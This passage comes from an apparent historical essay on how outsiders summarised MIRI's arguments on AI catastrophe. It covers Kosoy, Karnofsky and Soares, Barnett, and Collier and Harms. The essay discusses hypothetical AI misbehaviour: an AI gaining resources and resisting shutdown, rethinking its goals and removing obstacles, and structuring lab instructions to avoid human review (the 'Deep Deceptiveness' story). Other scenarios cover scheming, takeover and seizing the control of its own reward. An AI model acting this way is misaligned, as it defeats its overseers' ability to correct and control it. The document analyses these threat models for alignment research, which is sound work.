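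Suppose capability x follows 10/(10 − t) under the old approach and 1/(5.5 − t) under the new one, with t in years. The new approach starts far behind. Both reach 2 at t = 5, so capability doesn't jump when the new approach overtakes the old. But the rate of progress rises from 0.4 to 4 a year, and the date when the curve becomes infinite moves from year 10 to year 5.5. Forecasters who had fitted the old curve perfectly would have expected five more years and got six months. This is a clear argument for something like Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it is Kosoy's argument, and she also expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive than either man did.

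Kosoy's doubts about current methods were again mostly her own. Christiano hoped to break a task into steps small enough for a human overseer to check safely. Kosoy replied that this works for formal proofs, where each step is valid or invalid by itself, but that people often have to learn a new way of thinking to follow a complex informal argument, and they can't learn it from one small piece. She also thought imitation was wasteful because a model trained to predict text has to match the writer's spelling and style as well as the facts, so it needs far more resources than a system designed only to get the answer right.

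In the third part of her review, she was sympathetic to the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and called his prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson incredibly biased. But she thought Christiano had not addressed an important point Yudkowsky had made, which she gave from memory because she couldn't find the quotation. If the designers of a rocket overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually fuel-efficient. Likewise, a good future with AI is a narrow target, so whatever people don't know about AI should lower their estimate of success.

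Christiano had argued that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, so Yudkowsky should be less sure of disaster. If the rocket argument is sound, the same ignorance is a reason to expect disaster. The argument doesn't show how much that ignorance should change the odds, and problems do sometimes turn out to be easier than people feared. But it bears directly on the difference between Christiano's 20% and Yudkowsky's near certainty, and Christiano could list 19 agreements with Yudkowsky without mentioning it, even though it takes only two sentences to state.

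### Yudkowsky's reply to Kosoy

Yudkowsky replied to the review and rejected the name "Poet". He said Kosoy was wrong to describe him as thinking people could solve the problems on paper. He also didn't think they could do it by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping the good behaviour would carry over to stronger ones. He wrote that guessing the answer was "impossibly hard", even with some safe attempts on weaker systems. He thought humanity should "back off and augment intelligence", meaning make people smarter, before going any further. Kosoy thanked him for the clarification and changed "typical Poet" to "sort-of Poet", with a note about the difference.

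The reply also clarifies Christiano's first disagreement. Yudkowsky allows that people can make safe attempts before the critical one, but he denies that these attempts, even together with theory, will be enough. This position is weaker than the claim that people can't learn anything from them, and it is close to what the commenter suggested in 2022.

Kosoy's mistake is harder to attribute to an outsider's ignorance than most of the mistakes in Ngo's drafts, because she had been associated with MIRI for years and worked on the same kind of theory. She may have been describing a position that Yudkowsky once held, or that others at MIRI held. MIRI had spent much of the 2010s on mathematics that it hoped would make alignment possible, so it was natural to assume that its founder still put his hopes in theory.

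She asked Yudkowsky how smarter people would solve the problem. He said they could do it however they liked, and that he had guesses, but "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder". One reader objected that no scientific field has required newcomers to work out its foundations for themselves. He wrote that many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics but did useful work once others had given it to them.

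Another reader replied that anyone who wanted to know how Yudkowsky would approach the problem could read the more than one million words he had already published. Someone then asked whether anyone had actually come to understand his approach by reading all of that, and cited Kosoy's misunderstanding as a reason for doubt. The reader who had recommended the writings named Soares as an example, but didn't know how much of Soares's understanding came from reading, working directly with Yudkowsky, or thinking about the problem independently.

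## Karnofsky's 2023 summary, revised with Soares

In late 2022, Holden Karnofsky showed Soares drafts of a series about AI risk for his blog, Cold Takes. Soares told him they left out one of the key difficulties of alignment, and the two discussed it at length on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary of Soares's view, which they revised before publication until both were "reasonably happy" with how it described the difficulty and their disagreement about it.

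Karnofsky published the summary in March 2023 as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. He thought he and Soares had probably spent more time on it than on the exchange it summarized, which he considered sensible because trying to condense a view is a good way to find misunderstandings. Soares reviewed the whole post, and Karnofsky included his comments on individual sections.

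### Aims that help with almost anything

The difficulty concerns the popular plan of having AI do the alignment research. Soares thinks an AI trained to do research good enough to matter will by default pick up dangerous aims before it has properly learned what it must not do.

Karnofsky and Soares count an AI as dangerous if it is powerful enough to overcome humanity, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, and does not reliably avoid what Karnofsky calls "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as designing and releasing a bioweapon, in the situations it will really face. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and not being turned off.

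That is a fairly low standard of safety, since the AI doesn't have to share human values or let people turn it off in every conceivable situation. But Karnofsky could not state a simple rule for which actions are obviously dangerous. For example, developing a poisonous chemical that has other uses may be fine in one situation and not in another. Since nobody can write the rule down, an AI might learn a version of it that fails in unfamiliar situations.

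Karnofsky and Soares agreed that if developers push AIs towards ever more impressive results and reward whatever works, they strongly encourage instrumental aims. They also agreed that this probably teaches an AI to avoid only those dangerous actions that its overseers can notice and punish, which won't protect anyone once the overseers can't stop it. Karnofsky thought gentler methods might produce an AI that makes original discoveries in alignment and also learns its limits in time. Soares saw a deep tension between those two requirements. He thought the tension might be possible to resolve, but that most people weren't seriously trying.

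### An AI that imitates Alice

To find out where they differed, Karnofsky chose a simple training process that he thought was well towards the safe end of the range, though he did not mean it to be realistic. In it, developers train a model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 to predict text. He assumes this enables the model to stand in for the best alignment researchers and solve alignment mostly by itself. The developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would.

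Karnofsky was hopeful because Alice, like everyone, has some instrumental aims but would never do anything obviously dangerous. He and Soares agreed that a fully faithful imitation of her would be safe. The developers also want only imitation, so they are not pushing for superhuman results and have few opportunities to reward bad behaviour by mistake.

Soares expected the process to go wrong anyway. In the account he approved, the AI is a collection of "mini-AIs" that each match one pattern, and training strengthens the ones that improve its predictions. Early on it learns shallow patterns, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue, or that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network she starts on another. Once it has learned the shallow patterns, it has to predict what Alice will do in situations nobody has been in before to improve further, such as when she has decoded every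 neuron in a network and needs to work out how they fit together.

Soares thought that one of two things must then happen. The AI may fail to learn what it needs and wander aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again, which makes it useless. Or it may learn patterns that work for almost any goal, such as removing obstacles and reconsidering its goals, because Alice relies on them when she is stuck. In the second case, he thought, once the AI goes beyond its training, it will keep reconsidering its goals until they are strange, and will then remove whatever stands in their way.

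The AI could also learn Alice's decency, but Soares thought this would take far more training. Karnofsky offered several possible reasons. One is that people pursue instrumental aims all the time, so the training text contains many examples of this and probably far fewer that show exactly which actions a decent person would refuse to take. Another is that much good behaviour is ambiguous. Alice would not murder strangers for their money even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because it would be a bad plan. The AI can therefore predict her behaviour correctly without learning that she is decent.

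Another reason is that an AI in unfamiliar territory can notice that it isn't gaining power and correct its methods, but it gets no similar feedback when its idea of a forbidden action has gone wrong. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Karnofsky in 2013, when he said that reality "bites back" only against wrong beliefs. That was one step of the argument. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he had not previously understood the line of thinking in the post, and it took a long exchange for him to see how the whole argument worked.

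A reader added an example of how reconsidering goals could become dangerous. In it, an AI is given the task of making other AIs corrigible and discovers that corrigibility as first defined is impossible. A good researcher would ask why anyone wanted it and how else to get the same benefit. An AI that rethinks its main goals this way will tend to look for loopholes, and is likely to find them where its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. The reader considered this kind of rethinking less central to research than Soares did, and gave the argument less weight.

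### Two doubts and some numbers

Karnofsky had two main doubts. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things, and that an AI might do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many ways and not very reflective. He suspected the second doubt mattered more. If useful research did take an AI far beyond its training, he would find it much less plausible that its limits would hold. Soares clarified that he used "self-modification" to mean developing new concepts and thinking in qualitatively new ways, as human researchers often do, rather than rewriting source code.

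Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in the argument at around 85%. He thought someone who had studied the question in much more detail than he had might reasonably be about 70% confident. He said that if the Alice process had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, more realistic methods would probably share its advantages, and people might get lucky. If the chance was 10% or less, he said, they would need a big advance, for example in interpretability or training methods.

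Soares added that he was nearly certain of disaster because there were many separate ways to fail, not because he was nearly certain of claims like this one. Refuting the whole post would therefore remove only one of his reasons. If he were 85% sure of each of two fatal difficulties, and they were independent, the chance of escaping both would be about 2%. Real difficulties probably overlap, which would make that chance higher. Still, the comment helps explain why Soares was so much surer of disaster than Christiano.

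The two also discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributors to serious alignment papers while humanity was still alive. To show the standard, he listed papers and posts, including ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, and asked only that the AIs' work match the 20th percentile of the list. He would reconsider his own view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no alignment research of that kind.

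Soares was less hopeful about getting a clear signal, because people had often been excited about alignment work he considered "obviously hopeless". But he could imagine clear signals of this general sort and approved of being so explicit. Karnofsky could not find a similar test for his other doubt. He understood Soares to think that the limits would fail only in exotic situations, so good behaviour in ordinary ones would prove little.

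### What Soares approved

Soares said that the section on points of agreement seemed "broadly right" to him, and he endorsed the description of the main disagreement. He gave the same word-for-word answer to both sections that set out his own argument, saying that he broadly endorsed them, would not have used the same words in quite the same ways, and thought they were "pretty decent". He also confirmed that he and Karnofsky agreed about what would follow if the argument was right, including that many developers racing to build AI in this way would be a very bad situation.

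This is an endorsement in the strict sense, and it covers more of an argument than any earlier one. In 2017 Soares called two of Dewey's premises a decent summary but then changed one of them. In 2023 he raised no substantive objection to the finished account of his argument, though he did have a reservation about wording. Karnofsky mentioned that he and Soares used the word "aim" differently, and that he was using his own sense, in which an AI aims at something if it acts as though it is trying to get it.

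However, the endorsement comes only from Soares. Karnofsky called the disagreement he summarized one of his two biggest with both Soares and Yudkowsky, but he quoted nothing about the summary from Yudkowsky or anyone else at MIRI. The other disagreement was over the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities, which was an idea Christiano had found too vague. Karnofsky mentioned it only in a footnote to the summary.

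Joint revision also hides whatever Karnofsky first got wrong. Ngo and Yudkowsky had published their drafts and comments, but Karnofsky published only the final version, so readers can't tell how much of it he understood by himself and how much Soares supplied. A LessWrong moderator praised him for a serious attempt at Soares's ideological Turing test, but the summary can't show whether he would pass, because Soares helped write it.

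When a reader asked about a human researcher whose thinking ran 100 times faster, Karnofsky replied that he and Soares would probably both call this safe. Other readers doubted that it was safe, since a person who reflected for that long might also end up with bizarre values. The discussion did not establish whether Karnofsky had predicted Soares's view correctly.

### The objection Soares first raised

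Later that month Soares published his original feedback on one of Karnofsky's drafts as *Truth and Advantage* (2023), which makes a somewhat different argument. He imagined operators who want an AI not to notice that the Earth is round. While the AI is not very capable, they can feed it flat-earthers' rants. A smarter AI will compare shadows in two Egyptian cities and use trigonometry to calculate the planet's circumference. The operators can't train it not to use trigonometry without ruining its abilities, and if they block one way of discovering that the Earth is round, it will find another.

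Soares thought that if deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, training the AI to flinch from deception wouldn't change that fact. As the AI learned to think more abstractly, it would come across the same advantage in a form the flinch didn't cover. The main problem in the joint summary is that an AI learns its limits too slowly. The summary only briefly mentions the possibility, raised in the feedback, that an AI may learn them early and still get round them later.

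Soares argued that none of the four problems in Karnofsky's draft captured this one. Karnofsky told him that the issues they went on to discuss were somewhat separate from the point of the draft, and little of that material reached the final version. So the joint summary accurately records where their conversation went, but it doesn't fully convey the objection that started it.

Soares himself had trouble condensing the idea. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, also from March 2023, he gave a two-paragraph version and warned that it was a "sazen of sorts", meaning an accurate summary that is useful mainly to people who already understand the idea. He then told a long story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab and has learned to block its own deceptive thoughts. It notices that long instructions cause delays, but it can't consider that this is because people are reviewing them. So it takes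 a series of ordinary problem-solving steps, translating the problem into an abstract graph and solving it there, and gets a schedule that avoids close review.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, read a draft and asked why the AI would take such an elaborate route instead of a more mundane one. Soares called this a fine question and said he had "further distillation to do". He also worried that readers would decide he was obsessed with deception, as he thought they had earlier decided he was obsessed with mathematical proofs. Xu's question suggests that the joint summary was clear partly because Karnofsky kept asking questions until he could explain the argument himself.

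### The game behind Soares's confidence

When Karnofsky asked Soares where his confidence came from, Soares described a game. Soares names a way the imitation of Alice could go wrong after training. Karnofsky answers with a situation in the training data that would have corrected this mistake. Soares then proposes a subtler failure, or something else the AI could have learned from the same data, and the game continues. Soares wins if Karnofsky has to assume exotic and unlikely training data. Karnofsky wins if Soares has to assume that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the failure comes so late that people could carry out a pivotal act first.

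Soares said he had in effect played this game against himself, and that this gave him his intuitions about what research requires and why limits learned in training fail. He complained that people who expected the other side to win tended to argue from ignorance instead of showing how a round would go. But he admitted that the game was tricky because all the moves are made up and it is hard to agree on which side's moves are less plausible. He suspected this was "a frustrating answer".

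It frustrated some readers less than he feared. One wrote that Soares had never explained so clearly where his intuitions came from, but that understanding the explanation was no reason to trust it without working through the steps. Another reader wrote out a debate between an attacker and a defender. The attacker proposed that the AI would kill researchers who make AI more powerful, and the defender replied that the training text is full of arguments against this. The attacker then suggested an organisation so bureaucratic that Alice would not feel responsible for the deaths. The defender said this was a wild departure from her usual work of interpreting neurons. The reader moved slightly towards Karnofsky's view, but thought a more expert attacker might have won. They also couldn't tell whether the last exchange supported Soares's view, by showing how far reflection can lead, or Karnofsky's,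 by showing how implausible a failure has to be.

The argument itself therefore looks like codified knowledge. An outsider wrote it down, Soares approved it, and readers could find the steps they doubted. One later reviewer rejected a premise that both men had accepted, arguing that a faithful imitation of a human might be unsafe because many people would abuse unlimited power. Some readers still misunderstood the argument. One objected that GPT-4 had never tried to seize computing resources, and another explained that Soares would not have expected it to. The second reader understood Soares to doubt that such models could do important research and to have assumed otherwise only for the sake of the discussion.

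The confidence is harder to pass on, because Soares could state the rules of the game in a paragraph but not what he had learned by playing it. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about homework, except that Soares said what the homework was. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, a guide from June 2023, recommends something similar, in which people propose a way to make AI safe, look for flaws in it and repeat. Its author knew of no other way to train big-picture intuitions about which proposals are promising, and a commenter suggested Soares's game as a more specific version. If practice reliably moved people towards Soares's view, that would suggest he had learned something real from it, but one beginner's game is very little evidence either way.

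Karnofsky found the argument much more reasonable than the one he had previously attributed to this part of MIRI's case, which relied on theorems about coherent preferences. He accepted that it could plausibly make alignment very hard, but wasn't sure that his estimate of the overall risk had changed. He did not trust that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed. He also had the impression that several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, understood the underlying intuition and rejected it, though he was very unsure of this.

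Karnofsky was still hopeful about the plan two years later. By July 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave roughly even odds of things going well and listed training AIs as alignment researchers among the projects he wanted to see. Other researchers remain divided. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thought there was "a real shot" at doing it safely if people could evaluate the results and deal with AIs that scheme against them. Karnofsky and Soares had each expected to win the game, but the post doesn't include any rounds of it.

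## Readings of MIRI that its staff rejected, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Karnofsky, who let Soares correct his summary before anyone else read it, Matthew Barnett, another researcher outside MIRI, published his interpretation before hearing MIRI's objections. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), Barnett argued that MIRI had expected one part of alignment to be hard and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, suggested it was easier. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should become somewhat more optimistic as a result. All three replied, and none accepted his account of what they had argued.

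When MIRI's staff reject a reader's interpretation, the reader may have made a mistake, the original may have been unclear, or its author may have changed his mind since writing it. Barnett's case is useful because he quoted the texts he relied on, so other people can check them.

### A function that scores outcomes

A common complaint in 2023 was that Yudkowsky had said it would be hard to make an AI understand what people want, and that GPT-4's common sense had proved him wrong. Barnett rejected that complaint as a straw man and agreed that MIRI had never thought understanding was the problem.

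Barnett's own claim was about what MIRI called value identification or value specification. He took this to mean producing an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, roughly as an ordinary person would judge it. An AI could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when their literal words suggested otherwise. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate scoring function.

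He thought MIRI had described two hard problems, specifying the function and getting an AI to care about maximising it, and that its staff now talked as if only the second had ever worried them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was easy.

### How MIRI's staff replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping an AI's preferences. He said the complexity of human values made this unreliable process riskier, because designers who barely know how to put anything into an AI's preferences would have to put in something very complicated.

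He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect that someone will build one. He also admitted that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, so they hadn't phrased their older explanations to prevent this misreading.

Barnett said that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him. He guessed that Yudkowsky was answering a "stock character" representing everyone who had made cruder arguments, and said he sympathised. Barnett was right that in much of the reply, Yudkowsky denied something Barnett had also denied. But the comparison with ball bearings applies to Barnett's actual claim, since someone can have an excellent scoring function and still not know how to make an AI pursue what it scores highly.

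Soares tried harder to understand what Barnett meant. He wrote that he could "only barely maybe half-see" the argument. His first restatement ended up repeating the claim that Barnett had disowned. In his second, he supposed that Barnett thought values had proved easy to extract from human data, so they must be a simpler target than Soares had believed. Barnett said this came closest to what he meant.

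Soares had already answered this version in the comment where he proposed it. He wrote that answering ethical questions as well as a person does is not enough to identify what is worth optimising. He thought a careful person who could reflect for a long time might create a good future, but that this ability isn't contained in the person's answers to moral dilemmas. He expected a bad result if a powerful AI pushed as hard as it could towards GPT-4's idea of "moral". He also remembered predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so if he remembered correctly, he had no reason to be surprised by GPT-4's answers.

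Bensinger thought that people who suspected MIRI's staff of revising history wouldn't just take the staff's word for what they used to believe, so he went through Barnett's quotations one by one. At first he couldn't see why Barnett separated understanding values from having a function that scores them. After Barnett explained it again, Bensinger thanked him for the clarification but didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment.

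Other readers also had trouble with Barnett's argument. Linch wrote a summary that Barnett accepted with one caveat, but said he hadn't got the main point from the post alone. Barnett had warned that the post was easy to misread, and he later added a note at the top asking readers not to conclude that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values.

One reader in the same discussion tried something close to an ideological Turing test. Someone arguing MIRI's side had repeated Yudkowsky's old point that reality corrects an AI's wrong beliefs but not its wrong goals. The reader objected that training can correct goals too, because developers choose what to reward. He guessed the reply would be that training stops working once people can no longer judge the AI's reasoning, or once the AI has to act in situations unlike its training.

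Both guesses resemble things that Soares had told Karnofsky, but the actual reply differed. It used the example of training an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi, and believed that making diamonds would help, would behave just as well in training, so training couldn't remove it. An AI that had learned only half the goal, and merely liked carbon atoms, would be under no extra pressure to learn the other half. The reader knew MIRI's arguments well but didn't predict which ones the reply would use.

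### What MIRI had written before GPT-4

Critics cited Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) more often than any other essay. In it, a person in a wheelchair tries to save their mother from a burning building with an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The pump does not understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

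Yudkowsky argues that people value too many things to list. The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not traumatised, and would sacrifice the family dog to save her but not another innocent person. He concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". In his view, the only safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's values, which makes the wish unnecessary.

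In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have difficulty understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex those values are, and that this complexity matters because of what an AI would have to want. He also pointed out that the example doesn't contain an AI.

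The note is right to reject this reading. The pump fails because of the instructions it receives, and a genie that knew everything about the mother would be just as dangerous if it followed them. But Barnett had cited the essay for a different point, which the note doesn't address. He quoted a passage where Yudkowsky says that a finite description could cover all the judgements "you would make", and inferred that an ordinary person's judgement was a high enough standard. The essay supports this inference, because the pump's user has trouble only in writing down what they want.

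MIRI's technical agenda, in the 2017 version that Barnett quotes, contains evidence for both sides. It warns that a system clever enough to work out its operators' intentions will not necessarily adopt them, just as people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable don't give up contraception. Yudkowsky and Bensinger insisted on this distinction between understanding intentions and adopting them in 2023. But the agenda also calls writing out the operators' full intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It proposes that the AI learn values from data instead, as programs learn to recognise cats that nobody could describe in code. Barnett thought this was roughly all that the complexity of human values implied.

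A 2017 talk by Soares is better evidence for Barnett. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the AI's search for actions was properly connected to the resulting objective. A listener would have thought both jobs were large. In 2023 Soares said being able to aim an AI at anything at all was the larger job, and recalled having estimated it at 80% or more of the problem.

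Barnett also cited Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained ideas about alignment. One page describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the page, having this function "probably solves the whole problem", and as of 2017 no formal proposal for getting one had survived criticism. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's view that MIRI never thought such a function important. However, GPT-4 judged situations that people described in words, which is much easier than judging a complete physical description of the universe. The page is therefore good evidence that MIRI cared about the problem, but it does little to show that GPT-4 had nearly solved it.

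Yudkowsky wrote in his 2023 reply that MIRI is "always in every instance" talking about an AI's preferences and not its ability to predict. His statement is consistent with all of these texts, but it leaves out the objective that designers write down. In the older examples, the machine pursues exactly the objective it is given, so a mistake in the written objective is also a mistake in the machine's preferences. Developers of language models don't install a written objective this way, so they can write a good one and still train a model with different preferences. Barnett was asking about the written objective, but MIRI's staff thought he was asking about either the AI's knowledge or its final goals.

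Bensinger mostly agreed with Barnett's reading of his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), which people often cited as MIRI's answer to critics. Barnett had read it as warning that an AI would pursue the objective it was given too faithfully, against its makers' intentions. Bensinger said the essay, which he wrote before working at MIRI, seemed to assume that people could hand an AI a utility function they had written themselves. He now thought this assumption was false or badly put. He also said that MIRI's use of "value specification" had been needlessly confusing. Its staff had reluctantly adopted the term in 2014 for whatever would remain of alignment once they could get an AI to maximise diamonds. They considered that remainder a fairly small but not trivial part of the problem.

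MIRI's staff had also changed their minds about when AI would master language. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected AI to master language only just before it became dangerous, too late for that skill to help with alignment. Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language models so early, and called this an update to some of their models of AI.

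MIRI had therefore treated specifying values as a hard problem, as Barnett said, but it was not the only one, as his critics replied. They disagreed partly because their terms were unclear and partly because the way people build AI had changed. Soares added that the older texts stressed the complexity of values because he had usually started there, as it was the first step for most audiences. Later steps included having the AI work out what people value instead of having people specify it directly. In 2021, Yudkowsky warned that the time he spent on a point was a poor guide to its importance, but people reading the texts in 2017 did not have that warning.

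### Whether a short description of values would help

In 2024 Barnett replied to Yudkowsky's note beneath the original essay. He said that if people had a reliable function for scoring outcomes, an AI would only need to care about that function rather than something as complicated as human values, and that the instruction "maximise this" is short.

Yudkowsky granted that a perfect scoring function might simplify some approaches to alignment, but said those approaches would still be too hard because nobody can make an AI aim at anything in particular. He added that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

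Another participant illustrated Yudkowsky's side with an analogy. Alice wants cow cells that will grow into meat in a vat, which requires about 500 changes to their genes. Bob points out that someone has published a formula for choosing the right changes, so the target now has a short description. Alice answers that this would matter if she were picking computer programs at random, but she has no way of getting the changes into the cells. A critic replied that the analogy fitted the period when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, but that researchers now have several plausible ideas for using what an AI has learned to direct its behaviour.

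A commenter on Barnett's post had made a related argument in more technical terms. As an AI's model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to point to, including goals that nobody wants it to have. For alignment to get easier, human values would have to become easier to point to than those other goals. This is probably the best answer to Barnett, because the commenter accepts that GPT-4 made human values easier to specify and explains why that might not make alignment easier.

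Barnett called the problem he meant "outer alignment", the usual term for giving an AI the right objective, as opposed to "inner alignment", getting the AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky objected that someone else had invented this distinction years after the essay and that he didn't think it divided the subject properly. Barnett replied that he was only using the term as a description. Yudkowsky also wanted the essay's narrow point kept separate from the larger argument people had built on it. Barnett said he accepted the narrow point but doubted the larger argument, and thought he had already kept them separate.

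One participant said he had taken a while to understand Barnett himself, but thought Yudkowsky was too quick to treat new arguments as ones he had already answered. Yudkowsky wished people could bid money on the arguments they most wanted him to answer, because whatever he responded to, someone would say it wasn't the real argument. Answering everyone takes a great deal of time, but Soares's two attempts to restate Barnett's argument did more to clarify what Barnett meant than Yudkowsky's two exchanges with him.

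People kept discussing the essay after the note. In January 2025, a LessWrong writer asked in a post's title whether the problem in the essay had been solved, and writers on the site were still linking to the essay in spring 2026.

### The book and Collier's review

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tried to present their whole case to readers new to these arguments. Clara Collier reviewed it for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025) and found it more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they had not fully explained.

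Collier thought the most important premise was the intelligence explosion, in which AIs get better at AI research and so improve themselves even faster, until one surpasses all of humanity. People who write about AI risk often call this "FOOM". She described it as a key part of MIRI's story, on which everything later in the book depended. She was baffled that the book gave it only two sentences in the introduction and never defended it.

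Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about an intelligence explosion since its days as the Singularity Institute, and that Yudkowsky thought one at least somewhat likely. But he denied that the book's argument needed it. The second part of the book tells a story in which the AI cannot improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only long after people have lost control. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares chose this story to show that the argument works without an explosion. They also write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one.

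Harms seems to be right about the text. But he also wrote that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that the explosion was not essential. If a MIRI researcher learned this from the book, an outsider who knew MIRI's earlier writing could easily have missed it. Collier's mistake looks like the one Yudkowsky accused Ngo of making in 2021, when Ngo took an old argument for a central one.

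Collier replied that she should have been more careful. She had written several drafts distinguishing an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and other kinds of sudden change, but then used the most extreme version, which she now agreed was "not accurate". She still held a narrower objection, that the book's scenario made sense only if the first general AI was radically different from earlier systems.

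### One try

That objection concerns the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier thought people would have several chances if AI improved continuously. She inferred that the authors must expect a sharp break, after which everything learned from existing AIs would be irrelevant.

Harms replied that Yudkowsky thinks current work is relevant but insufficient. He compared the situation to an asteroid discovered so late that people have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Their experience with spacecraft would help, but a failure would still kill everyone. A weaker AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

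Yudkowsky had already told Kosoy almost the same thing, and Christiano had raised the same question in 2022. Three well-informed readers have needed a similar correction, which suggests that MIRI's usual way of making the point is misleading.

The correction also limits what can be concluded from the phrase "one try". If it means only that a fatal mistake would be final, Collier and Christiano can both accept it and still expect people to learn enough from weaker systems. Harms tried to state this view for Collier, comparing it to a video game where a player practises on easy enemies before meeting the hardest one. He thought the view had some truth, and asked her and other readers to correct him if he had missed anything.

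To justify near-certainty of disaster, MIRI needs another reason to think the lessons won't be enough. Harms suggested that weak AIs may have nothing to gain from scheming, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first to scheme seriously. But he said it might equally well resemble earlier systems, and that the argument didn't depend on which was true. He put more weight on the claims that alignment is extremely hard and that civilisation is too badly prepared. Collier could fully understand those claims and still disagree with them.

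Harms was also partly guessing at Yudkowsky's view. He presented his account of why current work is insufficient as something his "shoulder-Eliezer" would say, and wrote that he wasn't sure exactly what the real Yudkowsky would answer. His reply is good evidence of how one MIRI researcher reads the book, but not a statement by either author.

Collier reported that Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and said that policies like this would "tank the global economy". Harms accepted her description of the proposal but disputed her claim about its effects. Eight such chips cost more than $200,000, so few people own that many, and the book's online supplement says people could keep using existing AI tools. He agreed that stopping might leave the world poorer than it would otherwise have been,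 but said this was different from making it poorer than it is now.

### What people argued about after the book

Harms used a summary by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, to check whether the intelligence explosion was essential to the book's argument. He wrote that Wildeford had "nicely laid out" the central points. According to the summary, AI will eventually surpass people at everything, and developers train AI systems without understanding them well enough to choose their values. The systems will acquire goals of their own, nearly any of which will give them a reason to seek power, and people will have only one chance to get this right. The summary ends with a proposal for a global halt to large-scale AI development and, for readers who aren't fully convinced, preparations that would make a later halt possible.

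Harms, a member of MIRI's staff, endorsed a summary of the book by Wildeford, an outsider, and apparently had no part in writing the summary. That makes it better evidence of unaided understanding than Karnofsky's summary, although Wildeford had the easier job of condensing a finished book. Harms was also less strict about wording than Yudkowsky had been with Ngo. Wildeford wrote that AIs will "inevitably" develop their own goals and that superintelligence will "inevitably" cause extinction, and Harms quoted both sentences without comment. Yudkowsky had repeatedly corrected that kind of unconditional wording in 2021. Harms also said that neither Wildeford's review nor one by the blogger Scott Alexander captured his own perspective, but that both did a reasonable job of discussing their disagreements with the book without losing track of its main argument.

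A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares move between two claims. The first is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. The second, stated in the book's title without the condition about techniques, is that everyone will die if anyone builds it at all. The reviewer was quite sympathetic to the first claim but thought the steps from there to the second were dubious.

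Harms added a third version by explaining that the "It" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. The title is then nearly true by definition, and the whole dispute is about whether the superintelligence people build will be misaligned. A popular book's title is too short to include a condition such as "on our current trajectory", which Yudkowsky had accepted from Ngo, so readers who remember only the title will keep attributing the stronger claim to MIRI.

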